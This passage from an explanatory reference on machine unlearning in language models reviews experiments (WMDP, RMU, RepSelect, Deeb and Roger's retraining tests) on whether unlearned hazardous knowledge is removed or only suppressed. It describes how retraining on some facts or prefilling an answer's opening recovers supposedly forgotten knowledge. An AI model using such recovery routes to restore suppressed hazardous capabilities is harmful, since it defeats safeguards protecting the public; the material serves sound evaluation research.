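Pal and colleagues offer two reasons why so little text is enough. One is that a small number of technical words cause most of the unlearning. To test this, they had another language model, OpenAI's o1, pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity from a sample of the corpus. They deleted everything else and ran RMU for 300 passes on the resulting lists of words, which kept their original order.

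The lists produced most, but not all, of the fall in the biology score. When Pal and colleagues gave the resulting model the start of a passage from the corpus, it produced strings of "were" and "and" instead of continuing the passage. Models trained on the full text also produced gibberish.

The same treatment might reduce the Tessel Valley sentence to "express Arnby Colm", which doesn't include a departure time. If a model trained to forget that list of words can no longer give the 8:10 departure, it has learned to fail when those words appear rather than to forget a stated fact, and it would probably fail on the 9:10 departure as well.

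The biological lists may retain more information than this example does. A bacterium's name next to an enzyme's can suggest that the bacterium produces the enzyme, even without a verb. Running RMU on the same words in random order, or on words drawn from different articles, would show how much these pairings matter. The keyword runs also used far more passes than the standard run, so they show what effect the words can have with enough training, but not how much of the effect they cause in ordinary use.

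The other possible explanation, which Pal and colleagues suggest, is that the articles overlap so much that a few of them contain most of the information in the corpus. They hypothesize that the coreset effect would shrink if the examples were independent of one another, but they don't test this.

Redundancy could mean that the articles repeat the same facts, or only that they share vocabulary and style. If 30 articles state nearly every fact in the test, we can learn little from the result about whether forgetting spreads, but if they only share vocabulary and style with the rest, forgetting must have reached facts they don't state. Repeated facts are unlikely to be the full explanation, given the estimate of 21 answers per article, and the keyword lists show that RMU can cause most of the loss without complete sentences.

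Other results fit the idea that the particular facts in the sample don't matter much. Across the five random draws of 5%, the biology score after RMU had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points. Pal and colleagues also tried selecting articles by how strongly they affect the weights, how typical their representations are, and how well the model seems to have memorised them. With RMU, these methods gave biology scores between 26% and 31%, not clearly better than random selection. If each article removed only its own facts, no sample of 30, however carefully chosen, could bring the score on the whole test close to 25%.

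They also compared the weights themselves. If θ_s is the model unlearned on a small sample and θ_w the one unlearned on the whole corpus, they formed mixtures

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_s + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_w$$

for values of α between 0 and 1. The WMDP score stayed roughly constant along the whole path, almost perfectly so for samples of 5% and 10%. Two unrelated ways of disabling a model might not survive averaging like this, so the small and large corpora probably cause similar changes. The comparison is less informative about individual facts, because it uses the same overall score.

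If RMU depends on vocabulary here, as it seemed to with the word "Challenger", the WMDP questions are an easy test for it because they use the field's technical language. A dangerous fact from a neglected area of virology, with its own terms for organisms and techniques, might survive unlearning even though the average WMDP score is at chance.

### Chemistry as a test of where forgetting stops

Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions for WMDP but no chemistry forget corpus, because they weren't sure that unlearning hazardous chemistry knowledge would be worth the damage to a model's general abilities. They did test the chemistry questions on models that had unlearned biology and cybersecurity, which shows what happens to hazardous facts in a subject the corpus never covered.

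Scores barely changed after unlearning with RMU. Zephyr-7B stayed at 45.8%, Yi-34B fell from 58.6% to 55.4%, and Mixtral, a larger open model, fell from 55.2% to 54.7%. Yi-34B lost about a tenth of its above-chance accuracy, and a three-point change is within the margin of error for a single score on only 408 questions.

The earlier tests with CUT also include other methods, so they help show whether small chemistry losses come from forgetting or from general damage. LLMU is a variant of gradient ascent. SSD shrinks weights that matter more for the forget corpus than for the retain set.

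| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.5% | 42.9% | 44.2% | 58.5% |
| CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 40.5% | 57.0% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 39.3% | 45.2% |
| SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% | 41.5% |

LLMU removed 15% of the model's above-chance accuracy on biology, one of its targets, and 26% on chemistry, which was outside its corpus. The model's MMLU score also fell by 13 points, which suggests that the chemistry loss is general damage. SSD shows much the same pattern. An experimenter who looked only at the chemistry scores might conclude that these methods had extended forgetting to a new hazardous subject.

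CUT removed 89% of the above-chance accuracy on biology and 19% on chemistry. It removed only 4% on MMLU, so some forgetting may have spilled over into chemistry. The two subjects share some vocabulary, for instance about the effects of poisons on the body. But most of the chemistry knowledge remained accessible, and the spillover almost disappeared with RMU.

Zephyr-7B answered the chemistry questions as well after unlearning as before, even though they have the same four-option format as the biology questions and also concern weapons. This makes it less likely that the biology score fell because RMU taught the model to fail on any dangerous-looking question in that format, or damaged its ability to choose a letter. That specificity is useful when a developer wants to preserve neighbouring subjects, but it also means that a biology corpus gives almost no protection against chemical weapons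 knowledge.

SCRUB, another method in these tests, trains a copy of the model to diverge from the original's outputs on forget texts and match them on retain texts. It left biology accuracy above 40%. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because SCRUB, according to earlier research, performs poorly when the forget set lacks most of the data relevant to removal. If so, SCRUB was limited by how far its effects extend beyond its corpus. They didn't test this by giving SCRUB a more complete corpus.

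### Textbooks on harmless subjects

Forgetting can spread to related subjects more than the chemistry results suggest. Li and colleagues also built forget corpora from openly licensed textbooks on physics, law and economics, and tested the unlearned models on MMLU. They removed most of the exercises and equations from the textbooks, which ranged from high-school to graduate level. For each subject, they also tested a related one that the model should have retained: mathematics for physics, jurisprudence for law, and econometrics for economics. These are the results for Zephyr-7B with RMU.

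| Forget corpus | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law textbooks | Law (target) | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Law textbooks | Jurisprudence (related) | 71.3% | 37.0% |
| Economics textbooks | Economics (target) | 60.2% | 27.3% |
| Economics textbooks | Econometrics (related) | 45.6% | 41.2% |
| Physics textbooks | Physics (target) | 38.8% | 27.0% |
| Physics textbooks | Mathematics (related) | 34.6% | 29.2% |

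Across the three runs, the score on all of MMLU fell from 58.6% to between 54.5% and 57.1%.

This design has an advantage over the biology test because nobody wrote the MMLU questions from these textbooks. The target scores still fell close to chance, so forgetting doesn't require a corpus built from the documents behind the test. But a good textbook covers much of the material on an exam in its subject, so these scores again cover both stated and unstated facts.

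Unlearning law removed 74% of the model's above-chance accuracy on the related subject of jurisprudence, while unlearning economics removed 21% on econometrics. Jurisprudence uses the language of law throughout. Econometrics is largely statistics, and an economics textbook without most of its equations would contain less of the language of statistics. The mathematics result is harder to interpret because the model started less than 10 points above chance.

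Shared vocabulary would explain both these results and the survival of chemistry, but so would shared facts, since law textbooks may well discuss jurisprudence. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need related questions whose answers the textbooks don't contain, each written once in the vocabulary of the forget corpus and once without it. Law and economics suit this experiment because researchers could publish every question and let others check which facts the textbooks state.

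## Does a low score on untrained facts mean the knowledge is gone?

A model can score at chance on hazardous questions that its unlearning data never contained, even though every fact remains in its weights. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that works this way by design, leaving the main model's weights unchanged. A small separate model checks whether each prompt concerns a forbidden subject. If it does, the system adds noise to the numbers that represent the prompt before the main model processes them.

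Liu and colleagues trained the filter, a small model, on synthetic questions and kept the real WMDP questions for testing. With the filter in place, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 24.7% on biology and from 43.1% to 24.4% on cybersecurity, while its MMLU score stayed at 58.9%. With RMU, the same model scored 29.7% on biology and 57.5% on MMLU. By these scores alone, the filter is the better unlearning method, even though it removes no knowledge from the model.

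### Three explanations for a low score

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn 20 of the Tessel Valley trains, and the model can then no longer give the time of the last evening train from Durrow, which the forget corpus never mentioned. The training may have erased that time from the weights. It may instead have taught the model to fail on anything about the Tessel Valley line while the weights still store the timetable. Or it may have damaged the model so badly that it fails on many subjects, including railways.

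| Explanation | Harmless questions about the line | Questions on other subjects | Retraining on some of the lost times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected | The other times stay lost |
| Suppression of the subject | Fail too | Unaffected | The other times come back |
| Wider damage | Fail too | Many fail | The other times may come back, along with other abilities |

More than one explanation can apply to the same model, and how much each contributes seems to differ between methods. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) gives examples of harmless questions that the original model answered well and the unlearned one didn't. A model unlearned with RMU failed on a question about how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine. One unlearned with NPO failed on the best way to catch a butterfly, and one unlearned with gradient ascent failed on how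 to tell whether a mushroom is edible. These hand-picked examples don't show how common such failures are, but they are consistent with suppression for RMU and wider damage for NPO and gradient ascent.

The results on chemistry show a similar pattern. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) measures how easily a prompt can make a model produce the answers to WMDP questions. On chemistry, which no forget corpus in the experiment covered, the RMU model stayed close to the original, while the NPO models tended to get worse. The Challenger experiment in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* fits this pattern for gradient difference, which gave broken answers to harmless questions whether or not "Challenger" was capitalized.

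A low score sometimes means that the model has mainly lost its usual way of starting an answer. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model unlearned facts about invented authors and was then asked for an author's full name. When the prompt also included the opening of the answer, up to the word before the name, the model continued with the correct name, with a leakage score of 0.9. The name was still in the weights, but a test that only asked the question would have recorded it as forgotten.

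### Retraining as a measurement

Deeb and Roger begin with a definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model and U the unlearning process. The process has removed the answer if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

Here I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help you predict the other. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the original weights would differ slightly. After a complete removal, you couldn't tell from the unlearned weights which year was right.

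Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so they estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that the model knows, chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on four fifths of them.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining facts don't contain the answers to the test facts. If accuracy on the test facts rises, those answers must have been in the model's weights all along, and the retraining only made the model use them again.

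The 2024 experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and four datasets: the dated events, the MMLU categories, a 785-question version of WMDP filtered for the study, and invented names with random birth years, which the model first learned in extra training. Each run used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The unlearning texts were plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so the model could not pass or fail merely because the format was familiar.

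They compared gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on the wrong answers to each question. For each method, they chose a strength that lowered accuracy on the facts to keep by no more than 5%. Their measure is the recovery rate:

$$R = \frac{\text{test accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{test accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

Retraining the original model too is important because practice with the question format can raise any model's score. On the three datasets of facts from the model's original training, R was at least 88% for every method.

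This figure slightly overstates the recovery because it doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. If the original model scored 60% after retraining, for example, an R of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or 79% of the original's above-chance accuracy. A model that had lost everything would still have an R of 42% from guessing alone. Even with that correction, most of the information had survived.

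Stronger unlearning didn't change the result much. On the dated events, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the facts the model was meant to keep fell to 25%. After retraining, the model still did well on the events it was supposed to have forgotten. A model can therefore perform badly after unlearning and still hold the information.

A further experiment checked the test itself by retraining a model that had never learned the invented birthdays. Its best score on the test birthdays across several settings was 31.2%. This is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it is the best of several results, but it confirms that the retraining facts reveal almost nothing about the test birthdays.

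The other check used facts that were certainly still in the model after unlearning. The researchers taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers, so the knowledge stored there could not change, and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, compared with 82% on the birthdays meant to be kept, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect suppression even when only some of the birthdays are suppressed.

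A high score after retraining on some of the facts can show that the model kept the others, but a low score would be weaker evidence and wouldn't prove that they were gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest.

### A correction on invented facts

In an early version of the study, retraining also recovered the invented birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, the recovery rate with gradient difference and with wrong answers fell below 35%, which is close to guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. The recovery rate with RMU stayed high.

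Two of the methods seem to have removed most of the invented facts but almost none of the facts from original training. Deeb and Roger suspect that brief extra training changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easy to reverse. They tested only one invented dataset, but their result suggests that removing the invented authors and families used in other unlearning experiments may be weak evidence that a method can remove hazardous knowledge a model learned from thousands of documents. Even invented facts don't always disappear, as with the invented author whose name came back after a few words of prompting.

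### Does the result extend to facts outside the corpus?

In the main version of this test, the forget corpus states every fact, including those in the final test, so the recovery rates are for trained facts. They are indirect evidence about held-out facts. If unlearning leaves the facts it directly targets in the weights, it probably hasn't removed facts that it affected only through shared weights.

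Deeb and Roger retrained the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU and released. That model's forget corpus probably didn't state all the tested facts. Retraining on some WMDP questions restored most of the lost accuracy on other WMDP questions. If forgetting had spread to facts the corpus never stated, much of that knowledge was probably suppressed rather than removed.

They also compared different kinds of unlearning text. RMU did better than gradient difference when the text was related to the tested facts but didn't necessarily contain them. They take this as a sign that RMU's forgetting generalizes more. Retraining could largely undo RMU's effect on the invented birthdays, but not the effects of the other two methods.

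A common cause would explain both findings. If RMU teaches a model to fail whenever it detects a subject, the failure covers every fact in that subject, whether or not the fact was in the forget corpus. Retraining on some of the facts can then switch off that one reaction and bring them all back at once.

A direct test would divide the facts into three groups, with only the first in the forget corpus. The experimenter would unlearn the first group, retrain the model on the second and test it on the third. A low score on the third group before retraining and a high one afterwards would show that the unlearning had generalized but had only suppressed the knowledge.

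### A method that survives retraining

*RepSelect*, a method from 2026, does much better when researchers retrain the model. It starts from the weight gradient, the change in the weights that would make the forget texts less likely. Singular value decomposition splits this change into directions and ranks them by strength. The strongest directions are the least specific. When the team translated them into words, they found general terms such as "virus" and "RNA", along with "the" and "in". Weaker directions respond to narrow details. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest directions on the forget texts also accounted for 36% of the variation in the model's activations on harmless biology texts.

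RepSelect shrinks the strongest directions before it changes the weights. For a vector of activations a, the adjusted version is

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

where v_i is one of the k strongest directions (512 by default), λ_i is its strength, λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the k, and ⟨a, v_i⟩ is the amount of a that lies along v_i. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its size. The method treats the gradients at each layer's output in the same way, then makes a single change to the weights.

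To test it on biology, the team unlearned paraphrases of all 189 questions, retrained on paraphrases of half of them and tested on the other 95. They stopped each method once its predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted a fixed distance from the original model's. The score is the average probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer, so 25% has no special meaning here. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

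| Method | Before retraining | Highest score during retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect lowered the score after retraining by 4 to 40 times as much as the best competing method did. General ability hardly changed, with MMLU going from 64.0% to 63.8%, and the model continued harmless biology passages about as accurately as before. Little recovery and intact harmless knowledge are the results listed in the table of explanations for cases where the hazardous knowledge has been removed.

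NPO had barely unlearned anything within the limit on drift, so part of the gap reflects how little the competing methods could unlearn without disturbing the model. Raising the limit thirtyfold didn't close the gap. All the competing methods still scored above 11% after retraining, while RepSelect scored 0.5%. But at that strength, RepSelect's MMLU score fell from 71% to 49%. The team also chose every method's settings by their scores on the same test questions, which makes every method look better than it is. RepSelect still kept most of its advantage when they used the median setting instead of the best ones.

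It is less clear that RepSelect removes the facts. The team's own account of why it works is that retraining mostly moves the weights along the strong directions, which RepSelect avoids. Under idealised assumptions, they show that the share of a retraining update that can interfere with RepSelect's change is

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}$$

where the σ_i are the strengths of all the directions in order. A small ε_k means that retraining leaves RepSelect's change alone, whether that change erased the fact or only blocked it. This is close to the case that Deeb and Roger warned about, in which separate facts have separate blocks. The team also tried other recovery attacks, some of them designed with RepSelect in mind, and none recovered more than ordinary retraining.

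These results also don't show that RepSelect affects untrained facts, because the unlearning covered every question in the biology test. Its design suggests that it may affect fewer of them, since it suppresses the directions shared by facts about a subject.

The team did use separate examples for unlearning and testing when they targeted a tendency, such as giving harmful advice about animals. Ten examples produced more than half of the largest effect they achieved, and 90 produced all of it. But the effect after retraining was modest, lowering the probability of each token by about 13%. A tendency may also be a single behaviour that many examples share, whereas each fact in a subject has its own content.

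### Why shared features reach harmless facts too

The same team measured how strongly unlearning one fact affects others. For the small model Llama-3.2-1B, they calculated the weight change that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" and compared its direction with that of the change for other sentences, where 100% similarity means the same direction.

| Compared sentence | Similarity |
|---|---|
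| Another country's capital | Up to 84% |
| The same fact in German or Spanish | About 50% |
| The same fact in Russian or Portuguese | Weak |
| A fact such as "water contains hydrogen" | 7% to 10% |

An ordinary unlearning step aimed at Paris would therefore weaken the model's recall of Madrid as Spain's capital more than its recall of Paris as France's capital in another language. The same weight change would be useful generalization if the developer wanted the model to forget every capital, but damage if the developer wanted to remove only France's.

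Hazardous and harmless virology are in a similar position, because both use words such as "virus" and "RNA". Suppose that unlearning makes a model fail whenever such words appear and has no other effect. The shares of above-chance accuracy lost on questions with the same vocabulary would then all be equal:

$$L_{trained} = L_{held\text{-}out} = L_{harmless}$$

A model could have a generalization ratio of 1, which looks perfect, and still have lost the textbook facts as thoroughly as the dangerous ones. RMU appears to be close to this case, since lists of technical words alone produced most of its effect on biology. SHRED is near the opposite extreme, because it can't demote a concept that its forget texts never mention.

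Zephyr-7B's scores after RMU fit this description. The model lost 88% of its above-chance accuracy on WMDP biology, by Liu and colleagues' figures, and 97% on MMLU's virology questions, based on the scores given earlier. The two losses are too close to rank, but there is no sign that RMU spared the harmless questions.

*RA$^2$* (2026) asked two models which blood cells carry oxygen, after an introduction saying that the question came from a biosecurity review and that nobody wanted operational instructions. The original model correctly named red blood cells, while the RMU model produced an unrelated sentence about a group of people involved in accidents. One question is weak evidence, but a reaction to the words in the introduction would explain the RMU model's failure.

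The losses in jurisprudence and econometrics after RMU unlearned law and economics show the problem without any hazardous material. Liu and colleagues print the same scores after unlearning as Li and colleagues do, so these are probably the same runs and not an independent repetition. Their starting scores differ, however, which changes the shares:

| Unlearned subject | Share lost on it | Related subject | Share lost on it | Ratio |
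|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 86% | Jurisprudence | 76% | 0.88 |
| Economics | 93% | Econometrics | 28% | 0.30 |

A ratio of 0.88 on jurisprudence counts as a failure because Li and colleagues wanted the model to keep that knowledge, but it would count as excellent generalization if jurisprudence were a hazardous field that the textbooks had left out.

The damage to jurisprudence was avoidable. Liu and colleagues' filter lowered the law score to 24.5% and left jurisprudence at its original 74.1%, so the questions contain enough information to distinguish the two subjects. But the filter can be this precise because it only has to recognise a question, whereas an unlearning method that removes facts has to change weights that both subjects use.

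### When suppressing a subject may be enough

Some developers may be content to suppress a whole subject. For example, they might accept losing ordinary virology along with hazardous virology, since most people who use a chat assistant never ask about viral genetics. Li and colleagues suggest giving everyday users the unlearned model and giving approved users, such as virology researchers and security professionals, the original.

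Whether the knowledge is gone matters less when a company keeps the weights private and can apply unlearning last. Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not strictly require removing information, and that making it hard enough to reach may be sufficient. But they worry that developers tend to overestimate how well suppression holds, because nobody can try every possible prompt.

Unlearning hurts people who need the subject but lack approval, such as students. The harm is greater in cybersecurity, where Li and colleagues note that unlearning may hurt defenders as much as attackers. Suppression based on vocabulary can also miss some hazardous knowledge, so a company that relies on it would have to test held-out facts in both plain language and the technical terms of the forget corpus.

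None of this helps a developer who publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model. In the 2024 experiments, retraining on some facts brought back most of the rest, both for RMU and for the other methods tested.

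## Does forgetting facts also remove procedures and skills?

A baker knows the fact that a loaf is ready when its centre reaches about 95°C. She also knows the procedure: mix the dough, let it rise, shape it, let it rise again and bake it. When a loaf comes out dense, she can work out whether the yeast was dead or the kitchen too cold, and change the procedure next time. If she forgets the temperature, she can still make good bread by looking it up or by tapping the loaf and listening.

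A language model might be in the same position after unlearning. Suppose it loses all of the hundreds of facts about bread in a forget corpus. It may still have read recipes for pizza and buns, which follow nearly the same steps. It may also be able to reason that dough has to rise before baking because yeast needs time to make gas. If the user pastes in a recipe, the model needs few stored facts about bread to read it and work out what went wrong.

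Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help someone do harm. This inference is reasonable if the user depends on the model for facts, but weaker if the user already has the documents and wants help using them. Li and colleagues also point out that a model with a high score may know the facts but be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. A model could also have that ability but lack the facts.

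### Recalling a command and tracing a program

WMDP's cybersecurity questions test both recall and skill. Hu and colleagues reproduce one that asks for the first step in setting up part of a hacking tool. To answer it, the model has to recall a command. A document in the forget corpus uses the same command in a slightly different setting, so unlearning that document could plausibly make the model forget the answer.

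Another question shows a short program that repeatedly scrambles some numbers and adds up the results, and asks what it prints. The word "checksum" appears in both the answer and the forget corpus, but the corpus uses it only in a debugger's warning. Matches like this are why a keyword search that finds a match for 46% of the cybersecurity answers is weak evidence of what the corpus teaches. A model can't learn the answer from the corpus, because it depends on the numbers in that particular program, so the model has to work through the operations one at a time.

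Nearly half of the cybersecurity questions in the early version of WMDP (1,090 of 2,225) seem to test skills of this kind. On that version, CUT, the forerunner of RMU, reduced Zephyr-7B's score from 42.9% to chance. The model may have lost the skills along with the facts, or it may never have had them. If it was guessing on all 1,090 skill questions before unlearning, it needed about 60% on the other 1,135 to score 42.9% overall. That is plausible for a model that scored 65.5% on biology, and the whole drop could then come from questions that test recall.

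A stronger model would answer more of the tracing questions before unlearning, so it would have more skill to lose. Even then, its score could fall because the security vocabulary disrupted the model, much as the word "Challenger" did with RMU. An experimenter could check this by giving the model the same calculation in a program unrelated to security. Zephyr-7B's other scores suggest that much of its general ability would survive. After CUT, its score fell from 63% to 50% on computer security but only from 50% to 47% on college computer science.

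Hu and colleagues found that SHRED, their own method, lowered the cybersecurity score by only about 3 to 5 points. They say RMU lowered it much more because RMU disrupts reasoning about the whole domain, whether or not the corpus contains the answer. They don't report the separate scores for recall and tracing that would test this explanation.

### Why retraining tests leave out skills

Deeb and Roger left skill-based questions out of WMDP-Deduped, the filtered version of the benchmark that they made for retraining. Many of these questions share a template, such as asking which inputs would make a piece of code return a certain value. Training on some of them can teach a model to answer the others, so a higher score on the test questions wouldn't show whether the model had recovered a hidden skill or learned it again.

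Deeb and Roger found these questions by searching for phrases such as "What is the output", and removed near-duplicates by comparing the meanings of questions and answers. The filter was deliberately aggressive and kept about a quarter of the biology and cybersecurity questions. They say most of the excluded questions were false positives. They also say their method doesn't cover unlearning capabilities such as coding, because it is hard to divide a capability into parts that share no information.

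Later work has the same gap. *RepSelect*, whose forgetting survived retraining better than any competing method's, uses only questions from WMDP-Deduped with answers shorter than 60 characters. The team wanted answers they could separate cleanly from harmless words. An explanation of how to fix a failed experiment would rarely fit in 60 characters, so the method's success applies to short facts.

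The same problem affects the generalization ratio. Suppose a developer unlearns 50 program-tracing questions and holds out another 50. If the model loses the ability to trace programs, it will fail both sets, and the ratio will be close to 1. But the held-out questions test the same skill as the unlearned ones. To find out whether forgetting spreads from one skill to another, the developer would have to leave a whole skill, such as reading network traffic, out of the forget corpus.

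### Where models learn to carry out a procedure

A developer who wants to remove a procedure needs to know which kinds of text taught it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced models' answers back to the documents that seemed to have shaped them. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones to each of two Cohere models, which had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line and solving linear equations.

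The direct way to measure a document's effect is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called an influence function:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$$

Here f measures how well the model predicts a given answer, and its gradient shows how f changes with the weights θ. The last term shows how training on document x would push the weights. H is the curvature of the training loss, which accounts for how readily the weights move in each direction. The result estimates how much giving x slightly more weight in training would have changed f.

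They scored 5 million documents this way for every question. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, it appeared there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search of the collection found documents that contained the answer to a step, but those documents weren't among the most influential, so a lack of suitable documents doesn't fully explain the result.

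The influential documents for mathematics often showed how to do the calculation. For every slope question, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that explained the method in code or equations. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers, whereas most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents. Individual documents usually influenced mathematical answers less than factual ones. The factual answers drew heavily on Wikipedia and trivia, and the mathematical ones on maths texts, code and question-and-answer sites.

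The 5 million documents are only a sample of the training data, and the sample may have missed the most influential documents for mathematics if those are very rare. The models might then be retrieving answers after all. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant and partly because similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning mostly didn't share influential documents. But the tasks are much simpler than repairing an experiment, and laboratory skills may depend on training data in a different way.

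### What a procedural forget corpus would need

If procedures in other fields follow the same pattern, a corpus of factual statements would leave out many of the texts that taught the model those procedures. *RepSelect* trains on three short sentences per question, each stating little more than the fact, and reports that leaving out the surrounding text greatly reduced damage to the model. This suits the removal of facts, but such sentences contain few worked steps.

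SHRED might also leave procedures in place, because it targets the least predictable words in a text. In a bread recipe, these might include the oven temperature and the name of an unusual flour. The words that give the order of the steps, such as "then" and "leave to rise", are easier to predict, so SHRED would tend to preserve them.

A procedural corpus would need texts that show someone doing the task under different conditions. For baking bread, these might be recipes for several climates, a baker's notes on failed loaves, and forum threads where people diagnose each other's baking problems. The WMDP cybersecurity corpus is closer to this than the biology corpus because Li and colleagues set their filter to select procedural knowledge.

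Such texts also teach skills that the developer wants to keep. In the slope experiment, 18 documents that explained the method were among the most influential for the smaller model across 20 questions. Removing what those documents taught would make the model worse at every slope problem, including harmless ones. The retain set would therefore need examples of the same skills in harmless subjects, such as diagnosing a failed cake.

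Ruis and colleagues didn't test unlearning, so their results show which texts may have taught a skill but not what would remove it. RMU can disrupt a model's performance on a whole subject using lists of words that teach almost nothing. A developer might be able to suppress a procedure in the same way without finding the texts that taught it, but a user could then get around the suppression by rewording the task.

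### Rules that no document states

A model can also learn a rule from scattered examples. If its training data includes hundreds of journeys from Arnby that all start at ten past the hour, the model may be able to state the pattern even though it isn't written in any document.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this ability by fine-tuning models on five tasks in which the data only implied some piece of information. The models could state that information directly and use it in new kinds of tasks without first writing out any reasoning. In some cases, fine-tuning worked even when putting the same examples in the prompt did not. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that more capable models may infer more from such evidence, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

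Later work extends the idea to behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes research by Betley and colleagues in which models inferred, and could describe, the behaviour they were being trained to adopt. The paper also studies how models use facts from earlier training data to draw conclusions about procedural data, meaning examples of a behaviour.

These experiments add information to models and don't test unlearning, but they suggest two difficulties for it. The model answers questions about family trees by combining facts when asked, so losing one premise can block the deduction. A rule inferred during training may already be in the model's weights, and could survive the loss of the examples that taught it. Further training on harmless data might also rebuild a forgotten rule if that data contains enough of the same scattered evidence. An experimenter could test both possibilities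 with an invented rule, by unlearning either the examples or a statement of the rule and then asking for the other.

### Testing an unlearned model on a task

Li and colleagues, Deeb and Roger, and *RepSelect* all measured forgetting on WMDP by scoring answers to individual questions. None of these scores shows whether an unlearned model can still help someone complete a procedure.

Researchers have already built tests that could measure this. *K-Bench* (2026) lists several for biology, including BioPlanner, which evaluates plans for experiments, and BioLP-bench, which asks models to find errors inserted into laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on 108 questions about repairing common published protocols. Each question introduces a serious error, describes the result in the laboratory and asks how to fix the procedure. All the models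 tested scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with PhDs. On a separate set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions, all the models tested, including some of OpenAI's, beat the average human score of 40%. These results don't conflict, because the questions differ, but they show that one test of repair can't represent all of them.

Unlearning facts might damage some kinds of repair more than others. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory protocols, found that models did relatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse when a task needed an expert's sense of which approach was most likely to work. That sense may depend on many remembered cases, which unlearning could affect, whereas a model can reason from evidence in the prompt with fewer stored facts.

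A useful experiment would therefore compare the same model before and after unlearning on recall, on the order of steps and on repair, with and without a document that supplies the missing facts. These invented scores illustrate it for bread, on open questions where guessing earns nothing:

| Task | Original model | Unlearned model | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact about bread | 80% | 10% | 88% |
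| Put the steps in order | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| Repair a failed loaf | 60% | 35% | 42% |
| Repair a failed loaf, with a recipe supplied | 70% | 66% | 6% |
| Repair a failed cake, with a recipe supplied | 70% | 68% | 3% |

When the user supplies a recipe, the unlearned model is almost as helpful as the original, even though unlearning appears very successful when measured by recall. The main obstacle for the user is therefore finding a recipe.

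If the unlearned model did badly even with the recipe, it might have lost the skill, or the word "yeast" might have triggered a disruption. Replacing words like "yeast" with invented names, each defined by its role, would help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter could also train a small model from scratch on data without texts about bread. Whatever that model could do with a recipe would come from general skill, which a developer could remove only by making the model worse at other cooking.

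On a task with many steps, slight general damage from unlearning could look like the loss of a dangerous procedure, because small errors accumulate. If a model completes each step correctly 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 90% per step, it finishes 12% of the time. Tests with many steps therefore also need a matched harmless task of the same length to distinguish general damage from the loss of the procedure.

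## How complete must a forget corpus be?

A developer who doubts that forgetting will spread can add more facts to the forget corpus. The number needed depends on how thoroughly the model forgets the facts in the corpus and how far that forgetting spreads to the rest of the subject.

### Coverage and generalization

The following model is this reference's own and doesn't come from the literature. Suppose a forget corpus states a share k of the facts that a model knows about a subject. Unlearning takes away a share e of the model's above-chance accuracy on those facts. On the other facts it takes away e times g, where g is the generalization ratio. The share of the model's knowledge that is left is then

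$$1 - e\,\big[\,k + (1-k)\,g\,\big]$$

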